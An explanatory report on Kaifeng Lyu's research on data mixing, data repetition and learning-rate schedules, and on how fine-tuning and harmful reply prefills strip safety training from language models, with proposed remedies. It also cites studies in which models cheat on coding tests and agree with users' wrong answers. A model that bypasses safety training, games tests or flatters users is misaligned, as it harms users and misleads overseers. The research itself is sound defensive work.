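Language models learn mostly from web pages, with a small share of text from denser sources such as Wikipedia. While at the Simons Institute, Lyu worked on *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which examines how much knowledge a model takes from that small share. To measure exactly how many facts each model memorized, the team mixed web text with invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer.

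The number of facts a model memorized jumped once biographies passed a threshold share of its training text. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost nothing from the biographies at a 30% share, but about 80% of the facts at a 40% share. The threshold was lower for larger models. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

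Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, and the lowest loss comes from spending each unit of it where it reduces the loss most. If a fact is rare, improving predictions on web text is a better use of that capacity, so an ideal model doesn't store the fact at all. A larger model has already learned the most valuable patterns in web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), then the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to

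1/M^(α+1)

The team proved this for an ideal learner limited only by its capacity, not for gradient descent. In real training runs, they measured an exponent of 1.152, while the predicted value was 1.283. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer, so results from small models do not reliably predict how well a larger one will learn from a specialized source.

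The theory also suggests that removing some of the good data can help. If the good data's total share stays the same, each remaining fact appears more often and may cross the threshold. With 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model scored near zero, but it reached almost 40% when the team randomly removed about 44% of them. On real Wikipedia biographies, removing half made the model learn four times as many facts. Adding short summaries of the key facts produced a twentyfold gain. However, real sources mix facts of very different frequency and difficulty, so a whole dataset may not show one sharp threshold.

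### How often data can be repeated

Good text is scarce, so developers often train on the same data more than once. An earlier study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text. Under their formula, four passes over a dataset of any size are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh data.

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), Yan, Wen and colleagues, with Lyu as corresponding author, questioned that last assumption. They defined the *effective reuse rate* E(K, N) as the factor by which a dataset of N examples would have to grow for one pass over it to match K passes over the original. If five passes work as well as one pass over three times as much data, the rate is 3.

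For a standard form of linear regression with a constant learning rate, they proved that E is close to K while K is much smaller than log N, so each additional pass helps about as much as the same amount of new data. When K is much larger than log N, E levels off at a value proportional to log N. Going from a million examples to a trillion would double that value. If some features of the data are far more common than others, as some words are in ordinary text, the value grows faster, as a power of N.

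The team then trained language models on up to 200 billion repeated tokens. Repetition was again almost as good as fresh data at first, and the number of passes at which the gains levelled off grew in proportion to log N. This supports the main claim that dataset size matters, but the theory applies less directly to ordinary training because the log N ceiling comes from the constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls suitably, the ceiling in the same regression problem is at most a fixed number that depends on the data distribution, however large the dataset.

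### Saving the best data for last

A developer with a limited supply of good text might want the model to see it last, when the model can build on what it has already learned. Ordering data from worst to best is called a *curriculum*, but earlier studies had found little benefit from it. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, attributed this to the learning rate. Lyu was a corresponding author of this study too.

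At a constant learning rate, sorting the data from worst to best clearly beat random order. When the learning rate decayed as usual, much of the advantage disappeared, because the best data arrived when the steps were smallest. For example, if the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the last 10% of the data receives 1% of the learning rate summed over training.

The team found two remedies. One is to lower the learning rate less, and the other is to keep it constant and average the parameters from several points in the run, which reduces noise without shrinking the steps. These changes improved benchmark scores by 1.64% over random data order in models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. The evidence comes from real training runs, but the gain is modest and the models are small by current standards.

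Other groups have found similar effects. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), more curated data in the last 10% of training helped under a WSD schedule but slightly hurt under a cosine schedule, possibly because the cosine schedule's learning rate was already too low for the model to adapt. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that the best place for high-quality data can be well before the end of training.

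*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests the interaction more directly, with over 250 runs and a fixed amount of specialized data, mostly mathematical text. Introducing this data earlier and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout the period, while saving it all for the end worked better when the rate was constant. The best results came from keeping the learning rate high for most of the time that the model saw the specialized data, then decaying it briefly.

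However, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models adapted better to fine-tuning if their learning rate had stayed constant after warmup. Decay led to sharper minima than a constant rate did. Schedules chosen with the multi-power law are selected for their loss before any fine-tuning, so they may not be the best for a model that developers plan to fine-tune.

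## Why can a language model lose its safety training, and what does Lyu propose?

In an earlier study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One likely reason is that neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. Another is that some ordinary examples may teach a model to comply with requests in general.

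### Changing the prompt between training and deployment

A developer can wrap every user's message in a *prompt template*, fixed text and markers added before the model reads it. The template may include a *safety prompt*, a short instruction to be helpful but avoid harm. Developers commonly use the same template in fine-tuning and deployment, because models tend to do best on inputs that resemble their training data. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) that this practice makes the loss of safety worse.

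The team fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, on grade-school mathematics problems. They then measured its accuracy on new problems and tested it on 400 harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models often did badly. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. The results for fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

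| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in deployment | Accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | No | 20.32% | 2.75% |
| Original model, no fine-tuning | Yes | 6.52% | 0.00% |
| No | No | 33.39% | 11.00% |
| Yes | Yes | 33.51% | 18.08% |
| Yes | No | 31.59% | 6.83% |
| No | Yes | 30.00% | 1.08% |

The model complied with about 72 of the 400 harmful requests when the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and deployment, but with only about four when it was used just in deployment. Surprisingly, using the prompt at both stages was worse than never using it. The team's remedy, which they named "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (PTST), is to fine-tune without a safety prompt and then add one in deployment.

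In this comparison, PTST lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of the correct answers. The size of the drop depends on the prompt and the task. A template with safety reminders before and after the user's message gave 31.26% accuracy and only 0.17% harmful compliance. When the team fine-tuned the model on a general set of instructions instead, PTST gave better accuracy on science questions than using the safety prompt throughout, though they ran that experiment only once. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, PTST reduced harmful compliance from 27.00% to 4.50% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo had complied with only 0.75% of harmful requests, so PTST did not restore all the lost safety.

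Lyu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties the new, less safe behaviour partly to the template used in training, so a different template is less likely to trigger it, while the mathematical skill mostly carries over. In the table, removing the safety prompt after fine-tuning with it also reduced harmful compliance, which fits this idea. But changing the template isn't always enough, since safety still dropped noticeably when the team fine-tuned with one safety prompt and deployed with another. They did not know how the network combines a skill learned under one template with the caution that another template produces.

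Another common defence is to add examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. Adding 2,483 of these brought harmful compliance close to zero on requests that resembled them. The team also wrote 100 requests in a very different style, each beginning as a mathematics problem. Despite the added refusals, a model with the safety prompt at both stages complied with 12% of these, compared with 4% under PTST. This test is narrow because all 100 were variations on a single harmful request.

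PTST works only if the developer controls the template. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the safety prompt. The team mainly tested direct requests that the original model already refused, and they treated more elaborate attacks as a separate problem.

### Safety training that affects only the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered a more general explanation of why safety training is so fragile. The paper won the ICLR prize.

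A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If π denotes the model's probabilities, the probability of a harmful reply h₁, h₂, … to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model begins one. If a harmful reply does begin, the model is as likely to continue it as it was before the training. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow* safety alignment.

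The team first tested the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test requests, but to only 2.1% when the team made every reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

To find out whether real safety training does this, the team compared aligned models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful replies. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

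Dₖ = Σᵥ pₖ(v) log(pₖ(v)/qₖ(v))

Here pₖ(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v at position k, given the request and the reply so far, and qₖ(v) is the base model's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the aligned model gives one a 99% chance and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chances are 60% and 55%, it is about 0.005. In Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

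The usual training data help explain this, because people who write example answers have no reason to write a refusal that follows a harmful opening. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon stops producing harmful openings, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from them. Fine-tuning can then quickly undo the safety training. In one test with harmful data, six training steps raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most.

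### Two remedies

The first remedy was to train the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They also trained the model on its own answers to ordinary requests so that it would stay useful.

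Before this training, Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers between 42% and 57% of the time when its reply began with 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text. Afterwards, it did so less than 5% of the time. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safety less than before, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break it.

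The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself, by limiting how far the probabilities of the early tokens can move. For the token at position t, let Δₜ be the log of its probability under the original model minus the log of its probability under the fine-tuned one. The new training loss multiplies the token's usual gradient by

wₜ = 2/(1 + e^(−βₜΔₜ))

At the start, the two models are identical, so Δₜ = 0 and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, Δₜ becomes negative and the weight falls. The setting βₜ controls how quickly it falls. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight is about 0.02 if it is among the second to fifth tokens, but 0.89 if it comes later. Fine-tuning can therefore change most of the reply while the opening stays close to the original.

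Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful compliance from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the limit on early tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed. On mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful compliance only to 3.3%, but the limit reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost almost no safety on harmless data even without the limit. The method suits companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, because these companies can choose the training loss, but it can't constrain someone who has a copy of the model.

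### Does harmless fine-tuning still weaken newer models?

Later work found that fine-tuning on harmless data has less consistent effects on safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on five harmless datasets. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes over the data and then improved. After five passes, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the smallest model was less safe on average.

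Some of the apparent losses were measurement errors. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single meaningless character, and the automatic judge rated many of these answers unsafe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues had already found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could shift safety scores considerably.

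The learning rate also affects how much safety a model loses. *DataRx* (2026) reports that studies using low learning rates and models that start out very safe may underestimate the danger. Lyu's team used a rate of 0.0001 for Llama 2-Chat, five times the cautious rate in *DataRx*, because it gave good accuracy. The loss may therefore be larger or smaller in other models and settings, although developers who tune for accuracy could well choose a similar rate. *DataRx* also found that mixing in randomly chosen safety examples gave very inconsistent results.

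Few studies have tested PTST directly. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, compared it with a method that also uses different prompts in training and deployment. They request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then leave that request out in deployment. For example, they told a model to write code that passes only the visible test, and trained it on code that did that. The aim is for the model to associate the cheating with the instruction instead of learning to cheat in general.

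This mostly worked better than PTST in four settings: cheating on coding tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing hostile comments. In the third setting, the best of seven PTST prompts reduced the unwanted agreement only slightly. These tests don't refute the 2024 result, because their training data directly taught the bad behaviour or the misleading pattern, whereas Lyu's team used harmless data. But they do bear on the explanation, because unrelated instructions during training worked much less well, so a difference between the training and deployment prompts can't account for the whole benefit.

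In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained with a safety prompt and tested without one, the reverse of Lyu's method, because users of open models may not add a safety prompt. Their training rewarded safe answers directly, whereas PTST protects safety during training for another purpose, so their success with one small model doesn't contradict PTST. They also found that Qwen3 models gave unsafe final answers more often with their reasoning mode switched on. In one model, the rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Both modes use the same parameters, so fine-tuning could not have caused this difference.

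### Is the problem really the first few tokens?

Newer models still have trouble refusing once a reply has begun with harmful text. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time once a reply contained 100 harmful tokens. With 500 harmful tokens already in the reply, a Gemma 2 model with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

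But Zhang and colleagues also found that information about harm remains inside the model throughout the reply. Their method periodically inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn and reads the network's internal values at that point. A simple classifier using these values stopped nearly all harmful replies, even after 2,500 tokens. Safety training may therefore affect what the network represents more deeply than it affects what the model writes.

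Other researchers have tried to make safety training affect more than the opening of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. They started with versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi that had no working safety training. Compared with random order, their method reduced the average rate of harmful answers on three sets of unfamiliar requests from 23.5% to 9.9%. It also made unsafe text much less likely between the 20th and 100th tokens.

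Two other methods use reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its trained model differs greatly from the base model throughout replies to safety-related requests. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, and most of the change from safety training occurs around that decision rather than in the first few tokens. Safety training can therefore avoid shallow alignment.

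The most direct criticism is that depth is the wrong target. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Bochen Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have begun. (Bochen Lyu, of the University of Southampton, is not Kaifeng Lyu.) Even a base model can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well once it has begun, so the later tokens produce only small gradients and safety training changes them little. The same tendency can cause failures far from the opening, because if harmful text enters a reply after a long and proper refusal, the model may continue that text. A longer protected opening would not prevent this, so they propose training models to recover at any point. Their proof describes an idealized form of the effect, since it assumes that the base model is almost certain of every later token, whereas they measured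 next-token probabilities of around 0.5.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. This evidence does not show that safety is merely a filter added to an otherwise unchanged network.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so it matters whether a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor without copying its mistakes. Earlier experiments had shown that GPT-4 could outperform GPT-2 after learning from GPT-2's answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), joint first authors Medvedev and Lyu and their colleagues proved that a student can also outperform its teacher when both are very simple networks. Each network has a random first layer that stays fixed and a second layer that is trained.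 The teacher has few units, and the student, which has many more, is trained only on the teacher's answers.

The student can do better because gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others. In a simplified case, a student learns a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern by time t, where λ is the pattern's speed. Suppose the correct answer is a pattern of size 1 with λ = 1, and the teacher adds an error of size 0.3 with λ = 0.01. The teacher's squared error is 0.09. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the correct pattern but only 4.9% of the error, so its squared error is about 0.0003. Training must stop early, because a student trained forever learns the whole error and does no better than the teacher. Medvedev and colleagues also proved limits on how far the student can surpass the teacher. Their proof shows that the effect requires neither pretraining nor a complex model, but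 it doesn't show that a powerful model would learn safe behaviour from a weak supervisor.

### Lyu's views on AI safety

Interviews and recorded talks in which Lyu discusses safety are hard to find, and he has stated his general views on it only briefly, mainly on his homepage. There, he starts from the gap between average performance and extreme cases. For example, a model that wrongly complies with one harmful request in a thousand performs very well on average, but someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Lyu lists the work on feature averaging under the same heading.

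Lyu also asks which security problems "cannot be completely avoided", but doesn't claim to know. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derived limits on how much safety and capability a developer can preserve together. Their results cover only two ways of fine-tuning with safety in mind, so they don't settle his broader question.

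Lyu's most ambitious question is whether a systematic method, like that of cryptography, could permanently solve a large class of safety problems. Cryptographers define exactly what counts as breaking a system, then often prove that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem they believe is too hard. Such a proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no set of test requests can do. A similar guarantee for language models would need an exact definition of a harmful answer, but both of Lyu's 2024 studies relied on GPT-4 to judge harmfulness.
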